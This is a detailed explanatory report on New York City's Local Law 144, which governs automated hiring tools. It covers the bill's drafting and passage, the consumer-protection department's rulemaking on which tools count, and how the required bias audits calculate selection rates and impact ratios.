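# New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools, from bill to enforcement

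## How the bill was drafted, contested and passed, 2020 to 2021

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144* (2021) governs the automated employment decision tools (AEDTs) that employers in the city use in hiring and promotion. An AEDT is, roughly, software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and substantially assists or replaces human discretion. An employer or employment agency may screen people with an AEDT only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

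Such software can learn discrimination from past hiring records. Amazon abandoned a résumé screener that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The New York University computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich explained in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (2020) that the screener most likely did this because the company's past hiring had favoured men. By then Delta, Ikea, Unilever and other large employers had turned to AI to help assess applicants, according to CBS News' *New York City wants to restrict artificial intelligence in hiring*.

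In law, a selection practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but selects one protected group at a lower rate than another. If a test passes 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, women pass at half the men's rate, and the employer may have to justify the test even if no one meant to exclude women. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 between the two groups' rates is a sign of possible disparate impact. A low ratio does not prove discrimination, since the employer can answer that the practice serves a business purpose tied to the job.

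### The bill as introduced

Laurie Cumbo, the Council's majority leader, introduced Int. 1894 on 27 February 2020, when there were few similar laws to draw on. Illinois had passed the country's first the previous August, requiring employers to disclose AI analysis of interview videos and get applicants' consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Council Bill Would Regulate Use of Algorithms in Hiring* (2020). Cumbo wanted hiring tools to be tested as well as disclosed.

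The bill's main prohibition applied to sellers. Under the terms summarized by the law firm Crowell & Moring in *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020), a vendor could not sell a tool in the city unless the tool had undergone a bias audit in the past year. The vendor also had to offer a yearly audit at no additional cost, give the buyer the results, and include a notice that the tool was subject to the law. The bill defined the audit as "an impartial evaluation" to assess the tool's "predicted compliance" with the city's anti-discrimination code and any other applicable law on employment discrimination. The code covered fourteen characteristics, including age, race, creed, color, national origin, gender, disability, sexual orientation and caregiver status.

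The word "predicted" was awkward because a tool has not been used on the buyer's applicants before it is sold, so an auditor can only guess how they will fare. The bill did not say how to make this prediction, and Crowell & Moring pointed out that most private employers had no legal duty to collect demographic data on applicants.

Employers' only obligation was to tell candidates, within 30 days of using a tool, that they had used it and which job qualifications or characteristics it had assessed. A rejected applicant would therefore learn about the software afterwards, too late to ask for an alternative. The bill also applied beyond hiring. Its definition of an employment decision, which the Consumer Data Industry Association (2020) quoted in a letter of opposition, covered any use of a tool to "help to decide compensation or any other terms, conditions, or privileges of employment". The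 bill was due to take effect on 1 January 2022.

### The hearing of 13 November 2020

The Council's Committee on Technology took up the bill that November. Supporters substantially outnumbered opponents at the hearing, according to the Consumer Data Industry Association, which opposed the bill. That count slightly overstates the support, because New York University's Center for Responsible AI had recruited expert witnesses, as its directors write in *Public Engagement Showreel Int 1894*, and even supportive witnesses wanted a different text.

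Stoyanovich, who directed that centre, strongly supported the bill and asked for wider audits. She argued that an auditor should establish whether a tool finds promising candidates better than a coin flip does, on a population like New York's, using features relevant to the job. She called some tools that claimed to infer job performance from body language in interview videos "at best an elaborate random number generator". Her criticism matters for the bill because a tool that picks candidates at random selects every group at about the same rate, so it can pass a test for disparate impact despite being useless.

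Manish Raghavan, then a researcher at Cornell University, warned of a related gap in *Testimony of Manish Raghavan before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (2020). Without further instructions, he said, auditors would apply the four-fifths rule and miss differential validity, where a tool judges one group more accurately than another. For example, a tool might pass 20 of 100 white candidates and 20 of 100 Black candidates. If it picks the strongest 20 white candidates but chooses Black candidates almost at random, the selection rates match, but most of the best Black candidates are rejected. Raghavan thought the bill was a step in the right direction and asked the Council to make auditors report on differential validity.

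Raghavan also told the Council that an audit for compliance with every discrimination law "will not be possible". An auditor can compare groups only if someone has recorded who belongs to them, and few applicants disclose a disability or their sexual orientation. The Consumer Data Industry Association, whose members include credit bureaus and background-check companies, objected that to test a tool against every protected class, companies would have to ask applicants about their reproductive health decisions, citizenship and much else, and then store the answers.

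The association opposed the bill outright. It called the phrase "help to decide" so broad as to be meaningless, and argued that the Council would burden transparent software while ignoring the unconscious bias of human recruiters. The last point was only partly right, because the city's Human Rights Law already barred recruiters from discriminating, although they did not have to undergo an audit. The privacy objection was much stronger, and part of the final text appears to address it.

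Civil liberties groups disliked the bill for nearly opposite reasons. *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz* (Schwarz, 2020), given for the New York Civil Liberties Union, opposed the bill as drafted. The audit requirement applied only to the sale of a tool, so an employer who already owned one could go on using it without an audit, and a company that built its own, as Amazon had, would never fall under the law. The bill also didn't specify who should do the audits, so vendors, who had a financial interest in finding nothing, could audit themselves or hire a friendly firm. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, made a similar point about incentives, testifying that the vendors' customers are employers and that several vendors offered to cover those customers' legal liabilities (AI Now Institute, 2020).

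Two days before the hearing, twelve organisations, including the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Legal Aid Society, wrote to Cumbo that they could not support the bill as drafted. Their letter, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Int. 1894-2020* (2020), contains the best technical argument against auditing at the point of sale. City law measures disparate impact against the applicant pool for a particular job, which the employer has but the vendor does not. The signatories asked for independent auditors, data from employers, publication of results and a "banned list" of tools found to be biased. The bill did not penalise the sale or use of a tool that failed its audit. Albert Fox Cahn, who directed the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York civil rights group, told the committee in *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq* (2020) that a company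 whose audit revealed bias could go on selling the tool.

The twelve groups also wanted a private right of action, which would let a rejected candidate sue under the new law without waiting for a city agency. They expected the law to go unenforced otherwise, and there was some reason to doubt that the agencies could enforce it. Schwarz thought the city's Commission on Human Rights lacked the capacity to do so. Stoyanovich spent part of her testimony rebutting the argument that the city had too few resources for oversight, so someone had evidently made that argument. A year later, in the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's press release of 11 November 2021, Cahn said that city agencies had already told lawmakers they could not enforce the law. Cahn named no agency and was campaigning for a veto at the time, so the claim deserves some caution.

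### Disability groups, a moratorium and the vendors

Twenty disability and civil rights organisations wrote to Cumbo on 16 February 2021, evidently aware that the bill was up for amendment. Their letter, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Amendments to Int. No. 1894* (2021), starts from the same fact as Raghavan's testimony, that statistics cannot capture disability as they capture race or gender, because disabilities vary too much and people with the same one experience it differently. The signatories therefore wanted the Council to ask more of vendors and employers. Vendors would describe how they design for the bias that an audit will miss. Employers would give notice before the test, so that candidates could ask for an accommodation, and would let people opt out into an alternative that measures the same skills. Most of all, the signatories wanted the amended bill to keep covering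 disability.

By April 2021, some groups had given up on the audit. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Intro 1894-2020*, a letter from labour and civil society organisations, called for a complete moratorium on AEDTs until the city had a workable way to regulate them. The signatories argued that there was no consensus on what an effective audit would look like, and that such low penalties would become a cost of doing business. Only four of the twelve groups from November 2020 signed the letter. The signatories still objected that the audit covered only sales and that the bill did not require a third-party auditor, so the public redrafting happened between April and November 2021.

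Businesses were divided over the bill. Pymetrics, a New York company that assesses applicants with online games, lobbied for it, as O'Brien reported for the Associated Press in *A new bill would limit employers' use of A.I. hiring tools* (2021). Its chief executive, Frida Polli, called the technology "incredibly positive" but capable of much harm without more transparency. Pymetrics also stood to gain commercially, because it already published fairness audits and its competitors would have to catch up. O'Brien did not report how much the company spent on lobbying or which clauses it wanted. HireVue, which sells video interviews, welcomed the law after the vote. The Greater New York Chamber of Commerce expected employers to see little burden in it, and its executive director, Helana Natt, thought employers and employees should both know when hiring firms used such software. The text was much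 milder than the one civil rights groups had asked for, but these reactions are still hard to reconcile with the Consumer Data Industry Association's description of the bill as an obstacle to hiring.

### What the redraft changed

The drafting stamp on the New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A* reads 1 November 2021, 11:32 pm. The table compares that version of the bill with the one from February 2020.

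| Point | Int. 1894 | Int. 1894-A | Who had asked for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the audit | Sale of a tool | Use of a tool by an employer or employment agency | Schwarz had attacked the sale-only rule; so did the April 2021 signatories |
| Who audits | Unspecified | An independent auditor | The twelve groups of November 2020, Cahn, Schwarz |
| Notice to candidates | Within 30 days after use | At least ten business days before use | The twenty groups of February 2021 |
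| Alternatives | None | Candidates may request another process or an accommodation | The twenty groups, who wanted a firm right to opt out |
| Audit results | Vendor gives them to the buyer | Employer posts a summary on its website | The twelve groups and Schwarz wanted public disclosure |
| Groups the audit must cover | Every class in city law, disability included | Sex and race or ethnicity | Nobody on record; the Consumer Data Industry Association had objected to collecting the data, and the twenty groups had asked for the opposite |
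| Decisions covered | Hiring, pay and other terms of employment | Hiring and promotion | The Consumer Data Industry Association had attacked the old wording; the twelve groups wanted it wider |
| Free yearly audit from the vendor | Yes | No | Nobody on record |
| New right to sue | No | No; existing rights stay intact | The twelve groups, Cahn and Schwarz asked for one and did not get it |

The critics won more changes than their later statements suggest. The change from regulating sale to regulating use met Schwarz's objection about tools that employers build themselves, because the duty now falls on whoever screens with the software. O'Brien reported that the audits were unlikely to affect in-house tools at companies like Amazon, but the enacted text has no exemption for them. The twelve groups had also asked the Council to state that compliance would not shield anyone from other claims,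 and the final section preserves candidates' existing right to bring a civil action. The definition of a tool also moved towards the groups' wording, though the law uses "substantially assist" where they had proposed "aid".

They did not get any consequence for a bad audit result. An employer has to obtain an audit and publish a summary, but no ratio in that summary, however low, makes the tool unlawful under Local Law 144. A low ratio could still help a plaintiff suing under older discrimination law. O'Brien was therefore wrong to describe the bill as a ban on hiring tools unless an audit "can show they won't discriminate".

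The narrowing of the protected classes is the least documented of the changes. The new text refers to the EEO-1 categories of sex and race or ethnicity, which employers report to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Employers are most likely to have data on those groups, so the choice fits both Raghavan's warning and the privacy complaint. But Raghavan had asked the Council to be frank about what audits cannot detect, not to narrow what they test for. The change also did not fully solve the data problem, because employers file EEO-1 reports about their staff, and an audit of a hiring tool needs data on applicants.

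### Message of necessity, vote and lapse into law

The Council passed Int. 1894-A on 10 November 2021 under a message of necessity from the mayor, according to the printed law. New York's Municipal Home Rule Law normally forbids a council to vote on a local law until members have had the final text on their desks for seven days, not counting Sundays. The mayor can waive this wait by certifying that immediate passage is necessary. The bill then needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 34 of the Council's 51.

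It is unclear why this bill needed the waiver. If members had received the text on Tuesday 2 November, the morning after the drafting stamp, it would have met the seven-day rule with no day to spare. They may have received it later, or the Council's staff may have wanted the waiver as a precaution.

The bill passed 38 to 4. The New York City Council's *Minutes of the Proceedings for the Stated Meeting* (2021) show six members absent and two seats vacant that day, but the bill still comfortably cleared the higher threshold.

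The next day S.T.O.P. called on Mayor Bill de Blasio to veto the bill, arguing that its weak provisions would encourage companies to use biased tools. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation that had signed the February letter, was angrier about the process. Its *Flawed NYC AI Hiring Bill is a Cautionary Tale* (2021) accused the Council of weakening a promising bill "at the last minute behind closed doors" by dropping provisions on rulemaking and enforcement and limiting the audit to race, ethnicity and gender. The center's president, Alexandra Givens, told O'Brien that the audits could become a "fig leaf" for vendors of risky products.

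The two texts show that the complaint about protected classes is correct. The charge about rulemaking and enforcement is harder to judge because it concerns an intermediate draft. The enacted law mentions penalties for breaking "any rule promulgated pursuant to this subchapter" and lets the city's lawyers go to court, but it does not direct any agency to write rules. That is consistent with a late deletion, though it does not show who wanted one.

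De Blasio neither signed nor vetoed the bill. He probably did not disapprove of it, since his office had told the Associated Press that he supported it, and he had issued the message that allowed the Council to vote when it did. A mayor has thirty days to sign or veto a bill, after which it becomes law without his signature. Gajda (2021) calculated that this period ran to 10 December, so the enactment date is Saturday, 11 December 2021. The city clerk's certificate gives Monday, 13 December, because the mayor returned the unsigned bill that day.

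## The DCWP rulemaking and which tools the law covers

Local Law 144 was due to take effect on 1 January 2023, but the Council had not explained how much help from software amounts to "substantially" assisting a decision. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, had to define the term. The Council had not told any agency to write rules, so DCWP relied on its general rulemaking powers. According to DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), the rule was not on the department's regulatory agenda for the year because the department had not considered it when it published the agenda.

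### Two proposals and two delays

DCWP published its first proposal on 23 September 2022, 100 days before the law was due to take effect. It scheduled a hearing for 24 October but held it on 4 November. On 9 December it postponed enforcement to 15 April 2023 because of the high volume of comments, according to Epstein Becker Green's *New Proposed Rules for NYC's Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* (2022). DCWP published a second proposal on 23 December, held a hearing on 23 January 2023, and published the final rule on 6 April.

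That left nine days before enforcement, so DCWP postponed it again, to 5 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Audit Law* (2023) reports the second delay without giving a reason, but one may be that an employer that waited for the final text could not have given candidates the required ten business days' notice by 15 April. Businesses had also asked for far more time than the 90 days they got between the final rule and the new date. HireVue wanted six months from the final rule, the payroll company ADP wanted 180 days, and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted at least twelve months from 15 April.

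It is hard to say how many people commented. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) shows 20 online comments for the first round, four of them from one man, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) shows 19 for the second. Both figures are too low because some organisations did not use the online form. The US Chamber's January letter, for example, appears only in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023). The law firm Seyfarth put the first-round comments at roughly 180 pages. DCWP said commenters in both rounds included employers, employment agencies, law firms, tool developers and advocacy organisations. Stoyanovich, who had testified for the original bill, complained that vendors, employers and would-be auditors had dominated the discussion and that job seekers had hardly featured in it.

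### The definition in the law

The New York City Council set four conditions that a tool must meet to count as an AEDT. It must be a "computational process" derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. It must issue "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. The employer must use that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The decision must be an employment decision that affects natural persons.

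Neither the law nor the rule defines "computational process", and the phrase excludes very little, since all software computes. DCWP's definition of "simplified output" excludes more software. It requires a prediction or classification, such as a score for technical skills, a tag on a résumé, advice to interview someone, or a ranking of applicants by how well their cover letters match the job. Software that only translates or transcribes, such as a program that turns a recorded interview into text, falls outside the definition.

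Schwarz, again writing for the New York Civil Liberties Union, objected that transcription software has known racial biases and that employers can feed its output into other tools. The objection is weaker when an AEDT scores the transcript, because errors that lower one group's scores should show up in the audit of that AEDT. But if a recruiter reads a garbled transcript and rejects the applicant, the law doesn't require an audit.

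The law also excludes tools that do not support decisions and do not materially affect people. Its examples include junk email filters, firewalls, antivirus software, calculators, spreadsheets and databases, but a tool must meet both conditions to be excluded. A spreadsheet of applicants' phone numbers meets both, but an employer probably could not rely on the exclusion for a spreadsheet that ranks applicants with a formula fitted to past hires, because it supports a decision.

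An "employment decision" means screening candidates for a job or employees for promotion. This definition is narrower than the original bill's. The law blog Byte Back (2023) points out that it leaves employers free to use unaudited software for dismissals, work assignments and pay.

The law also leaves out most of what happens before someone applies. DCWP defined a candidate as a person who has applied for a specific position in the format the employer requires. Software that searches for potential recruits, or decides who sees a job advertisement, therefore falls outside the law. Such software can have large effects. In a 2015 study that Stoyanovich described to DCWP, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University created web profiles that differed only in their stated gender. Google showed advertisements for a coaching service for highly paid executive jobs 1,852 times to the male group and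 318 times to the female group. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked DCWP to extend the definition of screening to cover targeted advertising and recruitment. DCWP did not, and it would have struggled to do so by rule, because the Council had limited screening to candidates and employees in the law itself.

### Three ways to assist or replace a decision

Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer uses software to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision making if it does any of the following with the simplified output:

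- relies on it alone and considers no other factors;
- uses it as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

Suppose an employer scores each applicant on an interview, a work sample and a software assessment. If the software counts for 40 percent and the other two for 30 percent each, the software is an AEDT. If each counts for a third, it is not an AEDT, because it doesn't count for more than the other two criteria do individually.

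The difference may not matter to the applicant. Someone who scores 80 on the interview, 80 on the work sample and 20 on the software's assessment gets 56 overall under the first set of weights and 60 under the second. If the pass mark is 65, the software's score makes the applicant fail both times, but only the first employer needs an audit. The rule on overruling probably does not cover the second employer, because an employer that averages three scores never reaches a separate conclusion for the software to overrule.

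Data & Society, a research institute, asked DCWP whether the rule would cover a score that counts for 20 percent alongside eight factors that count for 10 percent each. It would, because the score outweighs each of the other factors. A score that counts for 49 percent falls outside the weight test if an interview counts for the other 51. The test depends on where the software ranks among the criteria, so a tool with less influence can need an audit when a tool with more does not.

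In what Schwarz called the "most absurd case," an employer could use two AEDTs with equal weight and neither would fall under the law. DCWP might answer that the combined score is itself a simplified output and that the employer relies on it alone. That seems a fair reading if the employer considers nothing else, but it fails if the employer adds an interview with the same weight.

### What changed between the three texts

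| Provision | First proposal, September 2022 | Second proposal, December 2022 | Final rule, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on the output alone | "rely solely on a simplified output" | No change | No change |
| Giving the output the most weight | "the output" must outweigh any other criterion | "the output" becomes "the simplified output" | No change from December |
| Overruling other conclusions | "overrule or modify conclusions" | "or modify" cut | No change from December |
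| Whom an employer screens | "someone" | "a candidate for employment or employee being considered for promotion" | No change from December |
| What a computer must identify | Inputs, their relative importance "and other parameters" | No change | "if applicable" added before "other parameters" |
| How developers refine the model | By cross-validation, or with training and testing data | No change | Condition cut |

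The most important change to which uses of tools the rule covers was the deletion of "or modify". If a recruiter rates an applicant 8 out of 10 and a software score brings the rating down to 7, the software has modified the recruiter's conclusion without overruling it. The September text would have covered this use, but the final rule covers it only if the software also carries the most weight.

DCWP's second *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) gives the purpose of the change as "to ensure it is focused". By April this had become "to ensure greater focus". A reasonable drafting argument for the cut, which DCWP did not make, is that almost any score an employer considers will modify somebody's conclusion a little, so the two words could have made the weight test pointless. For the same reason, the cut removed the easiest way to bring ordinary uses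 of hiring software under the law.

DCWP moved in the other direction on technology by giving a single definition to the phrase "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". Under that definition, the technique must generate a prediction or classification, and a computer must at least in part identify the inputs, their relative importance and, if applicable, other parameters to improve accuracy.

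Both proposals had also required developers to refine the model using cross-validation or training and testing data. In cross-validation, a developer fits a model to one part of the data, checks it on the rest, and repeats this with different parts. DCWP dropped that requirement from the final rule, saying it meant to expand the definition's scope. Morgan Lewis warned employers in *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Law* (2023) that less sophisticated tools might now fall under the law. For example, suppose a vendor has a computer choose and weigh résumé features by fitting a formula to all of a company's past hires, and never tests the formula on other data. That tool would have fallen outside both proposed definitions, but it meets the final one.

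Simple tools with rules written by hand probably still fall outside the law. Credo AI, which sells software for AI governance, gave the example of a program that scores a candidate's fit by counting the keywords a résumé shares with a job description. If a person chose the keywords and a computer only counts them, the computer has not identified any inputs or weights. The rule is confusing on this point because its examples of simplified output include sorting résumés by keywords. The two provisions are consistent only if a computer helped decide which keywords matter.

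Data & Society argued more broadly that people usually choose the inputs to a hiring tool, so many ordinary machine learning tools could fall outside a definition that requires a computer to identify the inputs. It wanted DCWP to delete this condition or make it an alternative rather than a requirement. The risk is real but somewhat overstated. The words "at least in part" may cover a tool whose inputs a person chose and whose weights a computer set, and some simple statistical methods also discard inputs automatically. DCWP kept the condition, so an employer could still argue that the law doesn't cover a tool whose inputs a person chose.

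Mike Fetzer, who commented in both rounds, wanted narrower rules. He proposed using the definitions of artificial intelligence and machine learning that Congress had adopted in 2020, and asked DCWP to remove "statistical modelling" and "data analytics". DCWP could not have granted the second request, because those terms are in the law itself.

The law covers a tool only if it meets both the technical definition and the test of use, so the wider definition does not make up for the narrower test. An employer can take even the most advanced model outside the law by giving it less weight.

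### Whether employers decide for themselves

Critics of the rule mostly argued that it would exempt the way employers normally use hiring software. BABL AI, an auditing company, wrote that recruiters typically see a score alongside an applicant's profile and other assessments, and that vendors design their tools not to overrule recruiters. An employer could therefore claim that its use of a tool met none of the three tests. Rafael Espinal, a former Council member who ran the Freelancers Union, thought the scope was so limited that the law would be "practically useless".

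BABL AI and Credo AI had a commercial interest in a broad rule, because covering more tools would bring them more customers. But Data & Society and the civil rights groups also favored a broad rule, and the business side largely agreed with them about the facts. ADP praised the first proposal because it left "supplemental uses" of machine learning outside the law. The two sides disagreed over whether those uses should require an audit.

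The most serious objection to the rule came from the worker-side law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp, which predicted that employers would describe every decision as holistic, with no dominant factor. Many hiring managers read a score, a résumé and some interview notes before deciding, so there are no numerical weights to compare. The employer has to describe its own decision process. If it concludes that the law does not apply, it publishes nothing and notifies nobody, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from an employer that uses no software.

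The final rule does not require an employer to record its reasoning. BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, Salesforce and Workday, asked DCWP whether a company would have to produce evidence that its staff could disregard a score. The proposed rule did not mention such evidence, so BSA inferred that none was required, and DCWP did not add a requirement to the final rule.

Still, employers do not have the final say on whether the law covers them. The test concerns what an employer does with the output, and DCWP does not have to accept the employer's description. The Center for Democracy & Technology worried about managers who rubber-stamp a recommendation, but an employer whose managers do only that is arguably relying on the output alone. That reliance would be hard to prove. Data & Society cited research in which people followed algorithmic predictions the vast majority of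 the time, even when told to use their discretion. An investigator could check for this pattern by counting how often managers departed from the software's advice, but would first need a reason to look. The rule also does not say whether such a pattern would count as giving weight to the output.

The rule's defenders have no good answer to the fact that an employer can openly avoid the law, without misdescribing anything, by lowering the software's weight in hiring decisions from 40 percent to a third.

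There was still a case for a narrow rule. The Council wrote "substantially assist", so some assistance must be too minor to count, and Espinal was wrong to suggest that the law plainly covered all kinds of automated hiring tools. An employer that uses numerical weights can quickly check whether the rule covers its tool. It could not do so under the Center for Democracy & Technology's alternative, which would have covered any output that was "an important or significant factor".

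NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, wanted an exemption for health care, mainly because of the ten-day notice period. It told DCWP that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in a year, about 29 for each, and could not process them effectively without data analytics. Another commenter, who gave his name only as Tim, argued that the alternative to software was a recruiter who glances at a CV for ten seconds and records no reason for rejecting it. If audits lead employers to return to that kind of screening, applicants may be worse off.

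The US Chamber of Commerce sought a narrower rule than this case supports. It asked DCWP to delete the tests on weight and overruling, and to exempt automated searches of résumés for skills and experience. The law would then have covered a tool only when an employer relied solely on its output, which would have given the words "substantially assist" almost no effect.

DCWP could also have given employers certainty without such a narrow test. TruEra, an AI company, suggested a list of examples. Software that reduces a large pile of résumés to a shortlist would be covered, and software that only stores and searches applications would not. DCWP did not adopt a list, but it added a sentence to an example in the final rule to clarify that an employer that screens résumés with an AEDT needs an audit even if it uses the tool only at an early stage and makes the final decision some other way. This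 suggests that the three tests apply to each stage of hiring separately. If software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants before anyone reads their résumés, the employer has relied on the output alone for those 900, even if its managers interview the rest carefully.

### Jobs "in the city"

Employers owe notice only to candidates and employees who live in the city, but whether a tool needs an audit doesn't depend on where applicants live. The law bars employers from using an unaudited AEDT "in the city" and defines an employment decision as screening "within the city".

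ADP asked DCWP in October 2022 to limit the law to posted jobs physically located in New York City, and repeated the request in January 2023. It warned that employers elsewhere might otherwise avoid considering city residents. Under its proposal, a job at a warehouse in Queens would clearly have counted as located in the city, but the status of remote jobs would have been uncertain. If a Manhattan company hires a programmer to work from home in Ohio, the job is arguably not located in the city, even though the company may do all of its screening there.

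The final rule does not define "in the city" or mention remote jobs, so an employer hiring remote staff cannot tell from the rule alone whether it needs an audit. DCWP addressed the phrase separately in an FAQ it published in 2023.

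## How the bias audit is calculated

DCWP prescribed a few calculations for the yearly bias audit and left most other choices to the auditor, including some that can change the result.

### Who may do the audit

DCWP's first proposal would have let a company's own staff audit a tool if they had not helped to develop or use it. In the second proposal DCWP tightened this. Under DCWP's final rule, an auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment", and nobody counts as independent who:

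- is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool;
- has an employment relationship during the audit with the tool's vendor, or with an employer or agency that wants to use it;
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in any of those companies during the audit.

Only the first bar is permanent, so a programmer who helped build a tool can never audit it, but an accountant who once worked for the same vendor can.

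ADP, BSA, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Partnership for New York City, which represents large private employers, all asked DCWP to allow in-house auditors again. BSA argued that AI auditing had no agreed standards and no professional body, so companies could shop around for an auditor whose methods suited them. In-house auditors would not fix this weakness, since an employee has even more reason to please the company. DCWP kept the three restrictions on who can be an auditor. It does not approve auditors or require them to have any qualifications.

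A vendor may hire an independent auditor for its own tool, according to DCWP's FAQ. The Partnership had asked whether an existing consulting contract, or a previous audit of the same tool, would count as a financial interest. Neither the final rule nor the FAQ addresses this, so an auditor who hopes to be rehired the next year probably still counts as independent under DCWP's definition.

It is also unclear how much of the work the auditor must do. DCWP told auditors in *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) that a business using or developing a tool cannot conduct the audit. But in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), Lam, Davidovic and colleagues describe a method they have used at BABL AI in which the client runs the calculations and the auditor checks the evidence. They argue that auditors who run their own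 tests are badly placed to judge those tests impartially. Their method may satisfy the law, which requires only an "impartial evaluation".

Under either method, the auditor depends on the client for data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, suggested that regulators rerun a small sample of audited systems to deter false reporting. They work for Eticas, which sells audits and software for complying with this law.

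### What data go in

The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records from employers' actual use of the tool. An employer may rely on an audit that pools several employers' records only if the employer contributed its own records or has never used the tool. It may rely on test data, which DCWP defined as any non-historical data, only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit.

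In one of the rule's examples, an employment agency has used a tool for six months, at first relying on an audit that used test data. That audit is now ten months old, so the agency will soon need another. Its six months of records are too few to audit alone, so it may give them to an auditor who combines them with other users' records, or it may rely on test data again. An employer whose three years of records are sufficient for an audit may use its own data or pooled data, but not test data.

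ADP welcomed pooling because it spares small businesses from paying for duplicate audits. The Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a pool can hide what happens at one employer. Suppose a tool selects 25 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women at one company, so the women's selection rate is 0.40 times the men's. If other employers contribute data in which the tool selected 500 of 1,000 men and 490 of 1,000 women, the pooled ratio is 0.95, and the company can publish that figure as its audit result. The center wanted auditors to use other employers' data only as a supplement and to report each employer's own data separately, but DCWP required neither.

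The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), whose members include specialists in employment tests, also objected that pooled records may not describe the tool an employer is using now. It argued that the same tool can affect applicants for management jobs and shop jobs differently, and that vendors keep updating their models. The FAQ confirms that the records need not come from the same type of job.

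DCWP did not limit how old the data can be or where they come from, although the audit should explain any selection by period or region. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspected that some published audits used data from outside New York because of the population breakdowns they reported. They recommended using only data from the past twelve months of hiring relevant to the city. That would make audits more relevant, but it would leave more employers with too few records and make them more likely to use test data.

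Test data are the least regulated part of the audit. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) point out that auditors can construct test data in several ways and get very different results. They also criticise the undefined phrase "statistically significant". A gap between two groups can be statistically significant, but a dataset can only be large enough to detect a gap of a given size. DCWP did not specify that size, so the auditor decides when the records are insufficient.

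Many applicants do not disclose their sex or race. BSA gave the example of an employer with 1,000 applicants, of whom 750 answer, and called the result "statistically meaningless". That is too strong, because 750 people are enough if they resemble the other 250, but they may not. Suppose half the applicants in each group are women. If the tool selects 40 percent of both sexes among those who answered, the published ratio is 1.00. If it also selects 50 of the 125 men who did not answer but only 25 of the 125 women, the ratio for all 1,000 applicants is 0.88.

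DCWP excludes people whose sex or race is unknown from the calculations and requires the auditor to report how many there are. The auditor does not have to report how often the tool selected them, although that figure would have helped readers judge whether they differ from the rest. The FAQ also forbids auditors to infer anyone's sex or race with software. An employer that collects no demographic data therefore has no usable records of its own and can use test data instead. This gives employers that expect a bad result a reason not to collect demographic data.

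### Selection rates and impact ratios

If a tool selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates:

- **Selection rate** = people in a group whom the tool selects or puts in a class ÷ all people in that group who applied or were up for promotion
- **Impact ratio** = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group with the highest rate

The auditor does this three times, comparing the sexes, then racial and ethnic groups, then combinations of the two, such as Asian women and Black men. If the tool sorts people into several classes, such as leadership styles, the auditor repeats the calculations for each class.

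The rule's main example is a tool that screens résumés. These are some of its figures:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.979 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

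The women's ratio is 47.0 ÷ 48.0, or 0.979 before rounding. In the combined comparison, white men have the highest rate, so every other group's rate is divided by theirs.

BSA wanted DCWP to drop the combined sex and race groups because federal regulators do not require them, and the US Chamber said employers do not typically collect such data. The Chamber's objection is weak because an employer that asks each applicant for both sex and race can usually combine the answers. The combined groups also show gaps that separate comparisons by sex and by race miss. If a tool selects 50 of 100 white men, 30 of 100 white women, 30 of 100 Black men and 50 of 100 Black women, both separate comparisons give a ratio of 1.00, but white women and Black men have ratios of 0.60.

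Combined groups can be tiny, which makes their ratios unstable. If the résumé tool had selected one more Native American or Alaska Native woman, the ratio for that group would have risen from 0.789 to 0.90. SIOP warned that such figures could mislead employers in either direction, and retrain.ai, a vendor of hiring software, asked for clearer guidance on sample size.

In the final rule, DCWP responded by letting auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The 17 women are 0.7 percent of the 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could omit their ratio, the lowest in the example. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want DCWP to remove the exemption, arguing that it systematically excludes some of the groups most vulnerable to bias. They have a point about who is affected, but the exemption is optional. An auditor who uses it must justify the omission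 and still report the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio with one division.

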